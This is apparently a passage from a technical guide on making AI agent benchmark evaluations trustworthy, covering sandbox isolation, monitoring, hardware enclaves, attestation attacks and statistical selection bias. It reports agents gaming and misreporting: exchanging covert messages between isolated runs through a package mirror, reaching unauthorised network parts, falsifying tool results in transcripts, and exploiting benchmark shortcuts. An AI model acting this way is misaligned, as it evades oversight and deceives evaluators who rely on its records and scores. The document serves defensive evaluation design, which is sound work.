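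Closing known flaws is not enough. OpenAI made repairs in early July, but the agents resumed their messages within days, using only the access they needed to install packages. The mirror still let one run leave traces another could read. METR notes that agents could see one another's ordinary package requests even before they began to communicate deliberately.

An operator can test whether information leaks between sandboxes by using two that should have no contact. A program in the first tries to leave a random value in every service it can reach, and a program in the second looks for it. The test should cover the gateway and the model provider's account, which sandboxes in every agent benchmark have to share to some extent. It should also cover indirect traces, such as lists of recent requests. For an optimisation benchmark, the operator should repeat the test between two cases of one evaluation,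 between a candidate's sandbox and the optimiser's, and between runs by different optimisers.

Monitoring has to continue throughout a run. In the exploits that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, after a period of legitimate work, so an inspection at the start would have missed most of them. A useful alarm for a package mirror would trigger on a request that matches no real package, or on far more requests than the task could need.

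On 27 June, responders at OpenAI knew that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, yet the run continued. Before the first run, an operator should decide which alerts will stop a run automatically, and require a named person to approve any restart. Those alerts should include contact between isolated runs and unexpected network access. Stopping a benchmark run by mistake does little harm compared with what followed in July.

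The monitor also needs records from outside the sandbox. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified tool results, after agents had learned to make one command appear in the record while another ran. The cases it found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. It was discussing training, so the two findings may concern different runs.

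OpenAI now recommends protecting each security objective with several independent controls, so that one unknown flaw cannot defeat them all. It also recommends that organisations have their own agents attack their systems continuously, because small changes often open gaps by accident. The firm's benchmark is much simpler, but a software update or a new permission could still open a route that was closed during testing. The firm should rerun its control candidates and the two-sandbox test after every such change, and pay for a new round of attacks when a much stronger model appears.

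## Hardware enclaves and remote attestation for outside parties

The firm can test its own boundary, but a customer who reads that the contracts agent scored 0.55 cannot see those tests and has only the firm's word that the boundary was in force. Releasing the server's code is not enough, because the customer cannot tell whether the firm ran that code. Remote attestation, the processor's signed statement of which software it loaded, lets the customer check this without controlling the machine.

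Suppose the customer wants to test the agent on 100 questions of its own. The customer won't show them to the firm, which could store the answers in the harness, and the firm won't hand over its harness or archive. They agree to run the test in a hardware enclave on a rented machine that the firm administers.

### From a measured program to a signed score

The procedure below follows the account that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, give of attestation, applied to the customer's test.

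1. The firm publishes the source code of the evaluation program and of the operating system beneath it. The customer, or somebody it trusts, builds the same software and computes its hashes. These are the measurements the customer expects to see.
2. The firm starts the software in an enclave. Each layer computes the hash of the next before handing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program.
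3. The enclave creates new keys for receiving encrypted data and for signing results. The private keys never leave it.
4. The customer sends a challenge, which is a random number it has not used before.
5. The processor puts the measurements, the challenge and the enclave's public keys into a report. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
6. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that chip, then compares the challenge and the measurements with its own. If anything differs, it stops.
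7. The customer sends its encrypted questions, together with the key that unlocks them, which it has encrypted so that only this enclave can read it. The firm supplies its harness and archive in the same way.
8. The enclave runs the test and signs the score, along with hashes of the questions and the harness.

The challenge prevents the firm from replaying a genuine report that it saved before changing the software. Including the public keys prevents the firm from getting a valid report from an honest enclave while having the customer send its questions to another machine.

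Step 1 works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds the published source gets an identical file. Otherwise the customer knows that the enclave runs some fixed software but not which software. The lowest layers, the processor's microcode and security firmware, are closed-source, so the customer has to trust the manufacturer for those. The signing key depends on these layers' version numbers, so the customer can refuse a machine with outdated firmware.

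The processor measures software only when it loads. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that permits remote login. After the processor had signed the report, an administrator could log in and change the program, and the report would still look valid. The agreed software must therefore exclude remote login and restrict every route by which data can leave.

### A prototype without a graphics processor

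*Attestable Audits*, by researchers at the University of Cambridge, applies this procedure to a model provider and an auditor who do not trust each other. Its protocol has three steps.

In the first step, which is optional, an enclave compresses the provider's model and signs the hashes of the original and compressed versions. During the audit, the enclave runs the auditor's code on the model and signs a statement that links one aggregate score to the hashes of the model, the code and the data. In the last step, a member of the public sends a prompt to the model in another enclave and receives the answer with a signed statement that this model earned the score. A conventional benchmark has no such step, so a company can submit one model for testing and serve another to its customers.

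The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so they had to run the model on ordinary processor cores instead of a graphics processor. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and compressed its weights to 4 bits each to fit it in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), a summarisation test and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke harmful replies).

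| Setting | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper says the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but the ratio for the enclave is about 48 based on the paper's prices. The ratio for four ordinary cores without an enclave is 21.7.

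Little of this cost comes from the enclave's protections. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower. Its price per token was 2.2 times as high mainly because the researchers had to rent a machine twice as large to leave room for the host system. The rest of the difference comes from running a language model without a graphics processor. At 1.84 tokens per second, the firm's seed, which uses 12,000 tokens per question, could need about a week to answer 100 questions, compared with less than two hours at the graphics processor's speed. (This is a rough upper estimate, because most of an agent's tokens are input, which models process faster than they write.)

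The compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% in the three settings that used it, a spread that the researchers attribute to randomness in the model's answers. The uncompressed model scored 58.9%. The signature from the first step proves that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but not that they perform equally well, so anyone who reads an attested score should check which version was tested.

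The protocol also depends on the company that makes the enclave, AWS, which also owns the machine. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on several companies' enclaves, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but it puts the model and the questions at greater risk, because a break in any one enclave would expose them.

### The double-blind pilot at Google DeepMind

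On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive member of Google's 2.5 family. The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), describes the two options outside evaluators have usually had. They can send their prompts to the developer, which then knows the test, or the developer can give them the model's weights, which it rarely does.

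AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran separate evaluations. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered hazards such as cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated both evaluations.

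The AVERI evaluation ran on one confidential virtual machine in Google's cloud, with Intel's memory encryption (TDX) and one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead. In their experience, the main burden was legal agreements and code review.

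Code review was difficult because each side had secrets in its code as well as its data. The evaluator could not safely approve a program it wasn't allowed to read, since the program might copy the prompts out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that even secret model code consists largely of calls to public functions, such as one that adds two lists of numbers. Each side may hide parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The enclave runs the code after both sides have approved it, and the result goes only to the recipients they agreed on.

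The pilot fell short of this design in several ways. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only public functions would have taken too much work, so the pilot still used some Google code that nobody outside the company could inspect or check against the list. Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knew this and accepted it. The enclave's operating system has public source code and published measurements, but outsiders cannot reproduce individual builds because each one includes a private signing key. AVERI also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report.

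Google therefore owned the model and the machine, and also verified the evidence. Isaac and colleagues' claim that Google cannot see the prompts is true only if Google's uninspected components do what Google has told its partners they do. The pilot was still an improvement on sending prompts through a commercial interface, where Google receives them in readable form and the evaluator depends on a promise not to keep them. Prompts sent that way could end up in training data by accident, whereas in the pilot Google would have had to subvert its own system on purpose.

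The public can verify much less than AVERI could. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's account, reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the responses from its run and gave Google a confidential report. The pilot protected two organisations' secrets from each other, but nobody published a safety score or a signed result that readers could check.

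It was still a large step from OpenMined's earlier trial with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing anything confidential.

Similar arrangements are in use or proposed for other kinds of evaluation. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that MLCommons' platform for testing medical models on patient data now runs in Google's confidential computing service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes enclaves for public bodies that use a language model to assess funding applications, so that applicants could hold those bodies to account without seeing the model.

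### Moving an agent benchmark into an enclave

In both the Cambridge prototype and the pilot, a model received fixed prompts and returned text. A benchmark of optimisers also involves a search, which may last for hours, and a candidate that runs code and calls tools. An operator who wants to attest such a benchmark has to decide how much of this the attestation should cover.

The search can stay outside the enclave if someone other than the firm owns the test. When a customer owns it, the customer releases the key to its questions only after the firm has sent it the hash of the nominated candidate. The optimiser therefore cannot have seen the questions, however carelessly the firm ran the search, and the enclave can refuse any harness with a different hash.

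Attestation is much less useful when the firm owns the test. The firm could run the entire search in an enclave and prove that the evaluation server never gave the optimiser a test answer. But the firm already had the answers, and a signature on the server's software can't rule out that it put some into the seed or showed them to an optimiser in an earlier, unrecorded search. An attested gateway is limited in the same way, because it proves what one search used but doesn't cover searches that went through another gateway.

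An attested test can still be flawed. If the firm's verifier is too lenient, the enclave will run it as written and sign the inflated score. A hash of the questions fixes which questions the firm used, but it doesn't show that they are representative or that the answer key is correct. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, similarly note that attested credentials for software agents authenticate "the container and not the content" and don't guarantee what the program will do next. Somebody therefore has to read the evaluation code and run control candidates before the score can be relied on.

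The enclave also needs an internal boundary, because its encryption does not separate a candidate from a grader in the same enclave. *Attestable Audits* runs untrusted code in a sandbox within the enclave. An operator could instead use two confidential virtual machines, one for the candidate and one for the oracle that holds the expected values. Each would check the other's attestation report before exchanging data. Like SplitBench, this design keeps the expected values out of the candidate's machine. It also hides the contents of both machines from the host.

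An attestation hash describes the software at loading, so it cannot reveal later tampering. If a candidate took over the verifier in memory an hour after loading, the hash would stay the same, and the enclave would sign whatever score the altered verifier produced. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model under test tried to change its harness or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt, but this contradicts their own explanation of attestation. To detect such a change, the operator needs separate monitoring, with the monitor in a place that the candidate cannot reach.

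The pilot's method of approving hidden code doesn't transfer easily to agents either. A model's code is mostly arithmetic, so a list of harmless functions can cover nearly all of it. A harness has to open files, start programs and contact a language model, and each of those abilities could also be used to get data out. The operator therefore has to control the harness's connections directly.

### Models and tools outside the measurement

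The connection to the language model is the hardest part to attest. The provider of a commercial model can read the customer's questions whatever sandbox is used. Attestation can show which model the gateway requested, but not which model answered, because it measures only the software on the gateway's side.

One remedy is to run the target agent's model in the enclave too. The pilot shows this is practical for a model that fits on one graphics processor. Larger models need several machines with encrypted connections between them, which Trask and colleagues name as their next goal. Another remedy is to use a model service that runs in its own enclave. The grant-evaluation paper describes one from Microsoft that publishes a list of approved versions of the model, its surrounding software and its system prompt. The gateway could check that service's report before forwarding a question, just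 as the customer checks the firm's report.

Tools raise a milder form of the same problem. A stored collection of web pages can go into the enclave, with its hash in the signed statement, so outsiders know exactly what the agent could search. A live search engine has to run outside the enclave, and its operator sees every query the agent sends.

The two sides must also agree on which results leave the enclave. If the customer receives the agent's full answers, it could ask questions that make the agent recite confidential contracts. If it receives only the score, the archive is safer, but the customer cannot see which questions the agent got wrong or whether the verifier scored an answer unfairly. In the pilot, AVERI saw all the responses, which suits a general-purpose model better than an agent with a private archive.

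### Running many times and publishing once

An attested score is evidence about only one run, so an operator can run the final test ten times, get ten valid signatures and publish the highest score. Suppose a candidate's score on OfficeQA varies as much as the seed's, with a standard error of 0.023. The best of ten scores would on average exceed the true value by about 0.035, which adds about 0.05 to the normalised gain. That is slightly more than the task's resolution band, so a candidate that is no better than the seed could appear to have improved on it.

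Companies have an incentive to select results in this way. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and published the best score. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta, which ran the tests before releasing Llama 4. Attestation would not have prevented this, since all 27 scores could have been genuine.

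A counter inside the enclave is a weak defence because the operator controls the disk and may be able to reset the counter by restoring an old copy. Trask and colleagues note that the party hosting the enclave also keeps one privilege, the ability to switch the machine off. An operator could use it to end a run that was going badly before the enclave signed a score.

The record of runs therefore has to be kept somewhere else. The operator can enter the candidate's hash in a public, append-only log before the run, and the evaluation program can require proof of that entry before it starts. If the operator then abandons the run, the log has an entry without a score, which readers can ask about. An outsider who owns the test can count the runs directly, because every new enclave needs the key again. If the outsider released the key only once, there was one run, provided the evaluation program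 uses the key for a single test and then erases it.

### Attacks on the hardware

Trask and colleagues describe an enclave as a system that a cloud company could defeat only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, show that someone with physical access to the machine may not need the manufacturer's help.

In all three, the attacker fits a device between the processor and the memory modules and uses the encrypted traffic to recover secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Battering RAM and TEE.fail work because current enclaves encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted text, so patterns survive the encryption. Changing this would require new hardware in the processor.

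WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5, and so affects the latest confidential virtual machines from Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs*, the researchers built their device from parts costing less than $1,000.

The researchers recovered the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. This does more damage than exposing the contents of one enclave, because an operator with such a key could sign a report for software that had never run in an enclave. The customer's checks in step 6 would succeed, and the customer would send its questions to an unprotected machine. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys can also defeat Nvidia's attestation for the graphics processors needed to evaluate large models.

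The manufacturers did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Nvidia acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

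These replies make the guarantee depend partly on where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* points out that the attacks are impossible without physical access, so a machine in a well-guarded data centre resists them better than one in an office. But the guards have to work for someone other than the distrusted party. If the firm ran the enclave on its own premises, the customer would have little protection against a determined firm. A cloud company with no stake in the contracts agent would be a better host. In the Google DeepMind pilot, the data centre belonged to Google, the company from which AVERI was hiding its prompts. There is no sign that Google attempted a physical attack, but AVERI relied on Google not to attempt one.

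A report from the processor shows that the chip is genuine but does not show where it is. The customer needs separate evidence of the machine's location, such as a statement from the cloud company that it owns that particular chip.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. Anyone with that secret should be able to compute the key for any firmware version, so requiring recent firmware would not be enough, and verifiers should refuse the affected chips. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious cloud host could use another AMD flaw, called Fabricked, to read a confidential machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Hosts can also sometimes infer secrets from side effects of a computation,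 such as its timing. In *SNPeek*, AMD classes the techniques of this type in one recent study as known and outside its threat model.

An ordinary optimiser working in a sandbox could not carry out any of these attacks, but the operator or host has the necessary access and may have months to prepare. Before relying on an enclave, an evaluator should consider how much effort an attacker would put into obtaining the secret. A set of 100 questions about contracts is probably safe if an attacker would have to break into a server to read it. A test set for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities would justify far more effort, so its owner should not rely on an enclave alone.

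### When attestation is worth its cost

An operator should consider attestation when someone who needs to rely on a score cannot repeat the test. Repeating the test, where possible, is usually better evidence because it doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer and may also reveal mistakes in the original set-up. For example, a reader who doubts a HarnessOpt-Bench score can pay for another run.

Customers can't repeat the test behind the firm's score of 0.55 without the archive, but attestation would not help them much, because the firm wrote the questions and had the answers all along. The firm would do better to let an independent auditor examine the questions and the saved versions.

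A test on the customer's own 100 questions is the case that suits enclaves. Each side has something to hide from the other, an outsider controls the test, and the harness, the archive and the verifier all fit on one machine. The language model must also run on that machine, or in an enclave that both sides can check. If it doesn't, a contract with the model's provider protects the questions as well as the hardware would.

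Even then, most of the expense is the time people spend reviewing the code, agreeing on what may leave the enclave and repeating the review when the software changes. For a single test, it might be cheaper for the firm and the customer to appoint an auditor whom both trust with their secrets. But if twenty customers want to test the agent every few months, one reviewed evaluation program can serve them all, and each customer only has to check that the program's measurement hasn't changed.

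## Reading a score that comes from a protected run

If the boundary held, the reader knows the optimiser raised its score without seeing the test cases or altering the verifier. The reader still has to judge how much the agent improved, because scores are noisy and both optimisers and researchers tend to pick the highest ones. HarnessOpt-Bench is a useful example because Ursekar and colleagues published both the average score and the range across runs for each configuration.

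The study tested five optimiser models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra), and Kimi K3. Each model worked on all four tasks, twice through its developer's own coding harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, and twice through OpenCode, an open-source harness. Including some additional configurations, the results cover 111 scored runs.

### From a gain back to a score

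The largest average gain on OfficeQA was 0.63, by Opus 5 working through OpenCode. To turn a gain back into a score, multiply it by the room above the seed and add the seed's score:

0.341 + 0.63 × (1 − 0.341) ≈ 0.756

The optimiser therefore more than doubled the seed's score. But the seeds are weak by design, so an agent may improve a lot and still be ordinary. As a second comparison, Ursekar and colleagues ran five ready-made harnesses on the same test cases with the same target models.

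| Task | Seed score | Largest average gain | Resulting score | Best ready-made harness | Resolution band (in gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.341 | 0.63 | 0.756 | 0.734 | 0.045 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.462 | 0.48 | 0.720 | 0.701 | 0.066 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.241 | 0.29 | 0.461 | 0.607 | 0.054 |
| GAIA | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.508 | 0.035 |

The best optimiser and the best ready-made harness differ by less than the resolution band on three of the tasks, but the optimiser scored well below the harness on Terminal-Bench. These gains show that an optimiser can bring a basic agent up to roughly the level of a ready-made harness on some tasks, but they are weak evidence that it can improve an agent that is already good.

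Studies with stronger starting points found much smaller gains. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the test. Across three optimiser models, the average test score was 63.2% both before and after the search. Each test task is worth almost 3 percentage points, so a small real improvement could have gone unnoticed. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from an OfficeQA agent that scored 68% on 76 held-out questions. Four methods of improving the agent changed its score by between −4.4 and +1.3 points.

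Searching for a better harness can still improve on a strong start when an agent adapts its harness to one long task. Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.8 rewrite its own harness while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games, which raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5. They didn't test whether the harness would help with other games.

A reader should also check what the improved agent costs to run. On the full set of Terminal-Bench tasks, Wang and colleagues compared five rounds of harness improvement with making five attempts at each task and letting the model choose among them. Neither method had access to the tests. The five attempts raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the improved harnesses scored 67.4%. If a new harness gains by making several attempts per task, its owner could probably have got the same improvement without searching for a new harness.

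### Separating a difference from noise

Opus 5 averaged 0.63 on OfficeQA through OpenCode and 0.59 through Claude Code. The 0.04 difference is smaller than the resolution band of 0.045, so these figures don't show which combination is better. The band reflects the median difference between two scores of the same candidate, so a difference just above it would still be weak evidence.

The band covers only the noise from rescoring a finished candidate. It leaves out the variation between runs of the optimiser, which can be much larger. Kimi K3 ran twice on OfficeQA through OpenCode and gained 0.23 in one run and 0.59 in the other, a difference eight times the band. The band also leaves out the effect of which questions happen to be in the test. A score of 0.756 on 99 questions has a standard error of up to 0.043 as an estimate of performance on similar questions, so the true figure could plausibly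 lie anywhere from 0.67 to 0.84. The choice of questions matters less when comparing two optimisers on the same test, since a hard set lowers both scores.

Ursekar and colleagues' main finding is that the choice of optimiser model affected the gain more than the choice of coding harness. Changing the model moved the gain by 0.142 on average, and changing the harness moved it by 0.079, with the task and the other component held fixed in each case.

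Both figures are averages of absolute differences, so noise alone would keep them above zero. Across the 40 combinations of model, harness and task, the two runs of each combination differed by about 0.09 on average. If the harness had no effect, the average of two runs in one harness would still differ from the average of two runs in another by about 0.09/√2, or 0.06. The observed harness difference of 0.079 is barely above that, while the model difference of 0.142 is more than twice 0.06. The model therefore probably matters more, relative to the harness, than the ratio of the two published figures suggests.

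The individual comparisons fit this reading. Across 20 pairs of model and task, OpenCode did better in 11 and the developer's own harness did better in 9. The clearest exception is GAIA, where Codex beat the best shared harness by 0.179 with GPT-5.6 Sol and by 0.131 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

After adjusting for differences between tasks, Ursekar and colleagues sort the five models into three tiers, with Opus 5 at the top, Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and Sol together in the middle, and Terra at the bottom. The benchmark also shows progress over time. On OfficeQA, the gain rose with each of five successive GPT releases, from 0.03 to 0.49. Five Claude Opus releases ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 but did not improve steadily.

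Optimisers that tried changes to more of the eight harness features gained more on every task, with rank correlations between 0.34 and 0.88. Those that spent more of their actions reading evaluation output gained less. Neither result shows that the habit caused the difference, since a stronger model may both explore more and write better code. The measure of exploration also seems to have missed edits made through a shell.

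### Picking the highest validation score

An optimiser that chooses by validation score will usually nominate a candidate that was somewhat lucky. Suppose the firm's optimiser writes several candidates, each with a long-run accuracy of 40%, and that all outcomes are independent. The optimiser is allowed 400 validation case runs in total.

It could measure four candidates on all 100 validation questions. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 0.049. The highest of four such scores averages about one standard deviation above the true value of 0.4, so the winner's measured score would be about 0.45.

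It could instead measure 20 candidates on 20 questions each. With so few questions, each score has a standard deviation of about 0.11. The highest of 20 scores averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner appears to score about 0.60. The illusory improvement has grown from 5 points to 20 for the same number of case runs, although the candidates are all equally good.

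In a real search, the bias is usually smaller if all candidates face the same questions, because they tend to fail the same ones and the differences between their scores vary less. Testing many candidates briefly can also be sensible when they differ a lot, since a rough test will often find one that truly scores 0.70, but it is a mistake to treat the winning score as an estimate of that candidate's quality. The optimiser could screen ten candidates on 20 questions each, then use the remaining 200 case runs to measure the best two on the whole partition. Scores on the 80 questions not used for screening would be free of the screening bias, although choosing between the two finalists would introduce a little more.

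Selection bias would explain why test scores in HarnessOpt-Bench mostly fell below the best validation scores. Ursekar and colleagues caution that they cannot tell selection bias from a mismatch between the partitions, because the test questions may be harder than the validation ones. An operator could estimate the mismatch by scoring the seed several times on both partitions. The seed existed before the search, so if it scores 0.45 on validation and 0.40 on the test, the difference cannot come from selecting among candidates.

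In experiments by Toledo and colleagues on MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on agents that do AI research, cites these experiments and attributes the gap partly to agents using one validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final version. However, picking the highest test score also rewards luck, so some of the increase would have appeared even if the validation scores had been sound.

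### Reusing one test partition

The test partition removes this bias from a single run because the optimiser never uses test scores to choose anything. The protection weakens over many runs. If teams publish their optimisers' test scores and others copy the features of the best ones, the test partition influences later designs even though nobody has seen a question.

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues described a reusable holdout, a way to answer repeated requests about a hidden dataset while revealing little about it. An analyst asks for a statistic, such as a model's accuracy, and the system calculates it on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two values are close, the system returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. Otherwise, it returns the hidden value with random noise added. The system limits how many of these noisy answers it gives.

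Blum and Hardt's Ladder, also from 2015, applies a similar idea to competition leaderboards. It releases a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the team's previous best, so competitors can't learn from small, accidental changes in the score.

Scores on ordinary leaderboards have often been reliable without such protection. A 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues covered more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a data-science platform, and compared public leaderboard scores with scores on the data that decided the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though competitors had repeatedly adjusted their models to the public scores.

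In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest that this is because successful strategies are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for the quirks of one dataset. They tested the idea with Claude-based research agents on eight datasets. In one experiment, agents that received only a single bit of information about each new model, whether it had beaten the best so far, did at least as well as agents that saw the full score.

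Limiting feedback in this way also limits how far a score can mislead. For results between 0 and 1, Bertran and colleagues bound the gap between the measured and true performance by

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of hidden cases, N is the number of different feedback histories that could have led to the chosen model, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. In their example there are 5,000 cases, up to 50 submissions and up to seven improvements. The bound is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement, by which point about 14 million histories are possible.

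Agent benchmarks have far fewer cases. With 100 cases instead of 5,000, the same formula gives worst-case errors of about 17 and 33 points. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but the formula cannot guarantee that a 10-point gain is real. The reassuring record of Kaggle competitions is also a weaker guide to benchmarks as small as HarnessOpt-Bench, whose test partitions have 36 to 99 cases.

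It is also a weaker guide when an agent looks for ways to exploit the data. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. They then had another agent summarise each strategy in a short prompt, and asked a fresh agent to rebuild the model from that prompt and the training data. The false improvements disappeared. Used as a test, this method caught every checkpoint that exploited the data and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. An operator could try the same with a harness, by checking whether a fresh agent can reproduce most of the gain from a short description. The error rates may differ for harnesses, because the published evidence concerns trained models.

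The Ladder and the reusable holdout work only if every test request goes through a server that limits its answers. HarnessOpt-Bench's test cases come from public datasets, so other teams can score their own agents as often as they like. A maintainer who wants a lasting comparison could keep a second test partition private and use it rarely, for example once a year to score all the leading optimisers together.

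### Choosing which runs to publish

People can introduce selection bias after the optimiser has finished. An evaluation server can hide test scores from the optimiser, but the researchers who run the server see all the scores and decide which to report.

Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs show how much the choice of which result to report can matter. In a simulation of customer service for a shop, a simple hill-climbing optimiser raised the harness's held-out score by 23.0 percentage points in its best run and 3.2 on average, but lowered it by 13.5 in its worst run. Zhao and colleagues' own optimiser raised the score by 21.6 points in its best run, 14.9 on average and 5.4 in its worst run. Reporting only the best runs would have ranked the two optimisers in the wrong order for almost any practical purpose.

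Zhao and colleagues avoid this by choosing a run without looking at the held-out cases, and they label anything chosen by its test score an "oracle ceiling". A company that wants the best harness from several searches can likewise compare their validation scores and test only the winner.

Ursekar and colleagues ran each configuration of their main comparison twice and published the average and the range, which prevents the simplest form of selection, reporting only the better run. That would have raised the gain for Kimi K3 with OpenCode on OfficeQA from 0.41 to 0.59. But two runs are too few to estimate how much a configuration varies. The gain of 0.63 is the highest of ten averages on OfficeQA, so running that configuration again would probably give a slightly lower gain.

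### Strategies fitted to one evaluator

Ursekar and colleagues describe HarnessOpt-Bench as "hack-resistant, not hackproof". The optimiser cannot reach the test cases, but the development, validation and test partitions share the same document formats, tools and verifier. An optimiser can learn the peculiarities of these shared components from the feedback it is allowed to see, and a harness that exploits them will do well on the test partition too.

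Zhu and colleagues call such a strategy a benchmark-wide shortcut. In OfficeQA's collection of US Treasury documents, for example, units such as "in thousands of dollars" almost always appear directly before a table. A harness can learn to look for them there, which works on every partition but would fail if the documents had a different layout. Held-back questions cannot expose the shortcut, because they use the same documents.

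Zhu and colleagues look for shortcuts by changing how the benchmark presents its tasks, while keeping the questions and answers the same, and comparing the harness's gain before and after. In one OfficeQA search, an early candidate scored 8.2 points above the starting harness on the 49 questions used for the search. When they changed the format in which the search tool returned documents, the candidate scored 5.1 points below the starting harness.

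The effect also appears on held-out tasks. Zhu and colleagues built an artificial benchmark of questions about account ledgers and planted shortcuts in it. A method called HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points on 208 held-out tasks, but only 3.0 after they removed the shortcuts. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, reformatting the task descriptions and tool output reduced the same method's gain from 8.6 points to 3.8. That comparison used only 21 tasks with five runs each, so the drop is a net difference of five successes in 105 runs.

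Sensitivity to a format is sometimes acceptable. If the firm's archive will keep its present layout, a harness adapted to that layout will serve the firm's customers well. But the same adaptation makes the score misleading in a benchmark that claims to measure general skill at improving agents.

Ursekar and colleagues propose varying the cases, tools and verifier between runs, which would expose dependence on any of the three. Stored answers would fail on new cases, code that relies on a search tool's output format would fail when that format changed, and a second verifier could reject answers that satisfy only a loose rule in the first.

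Zhu and colleagues' results show that such variation makes scores harder to compare. Removing the shortcuts from the ledger benchmark cut the starting harness's score from 82% to 15%. If an operator had compared the candidates' new scores with the old baseline, every optimiser would have appeared to do great damage. The server would therefore have to measure the seed again under every variant instead of reusing one baseline. The operator should also give all optimisers the same set of variants, or one could win by drawing easier ones. Running a reference solution on each variant would confirm that the task is still solvable.

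Even a gain that survives these changes may not extend to other kinds of work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested a harness that an automated search had developed on three tasks in optimizing computer systems. The harness raised the average score by 0.12 on those tasks, by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, and by 0.03 with a different model, but it brought no clear gain on unrelated types of task. HarnessOpt-Bench uses one target model per task and requires harnesses written in Python, so it doesn't show how its gains would transfer.

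### More reliable answers or newly solvable tasks

An average score can rise because the agent solves new tasks, or because it succeeds more often on tasks it already solved some of the time. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by running agents many times on each task and comparing the average success rate of a single attempt with the share of tasks solved at least once.

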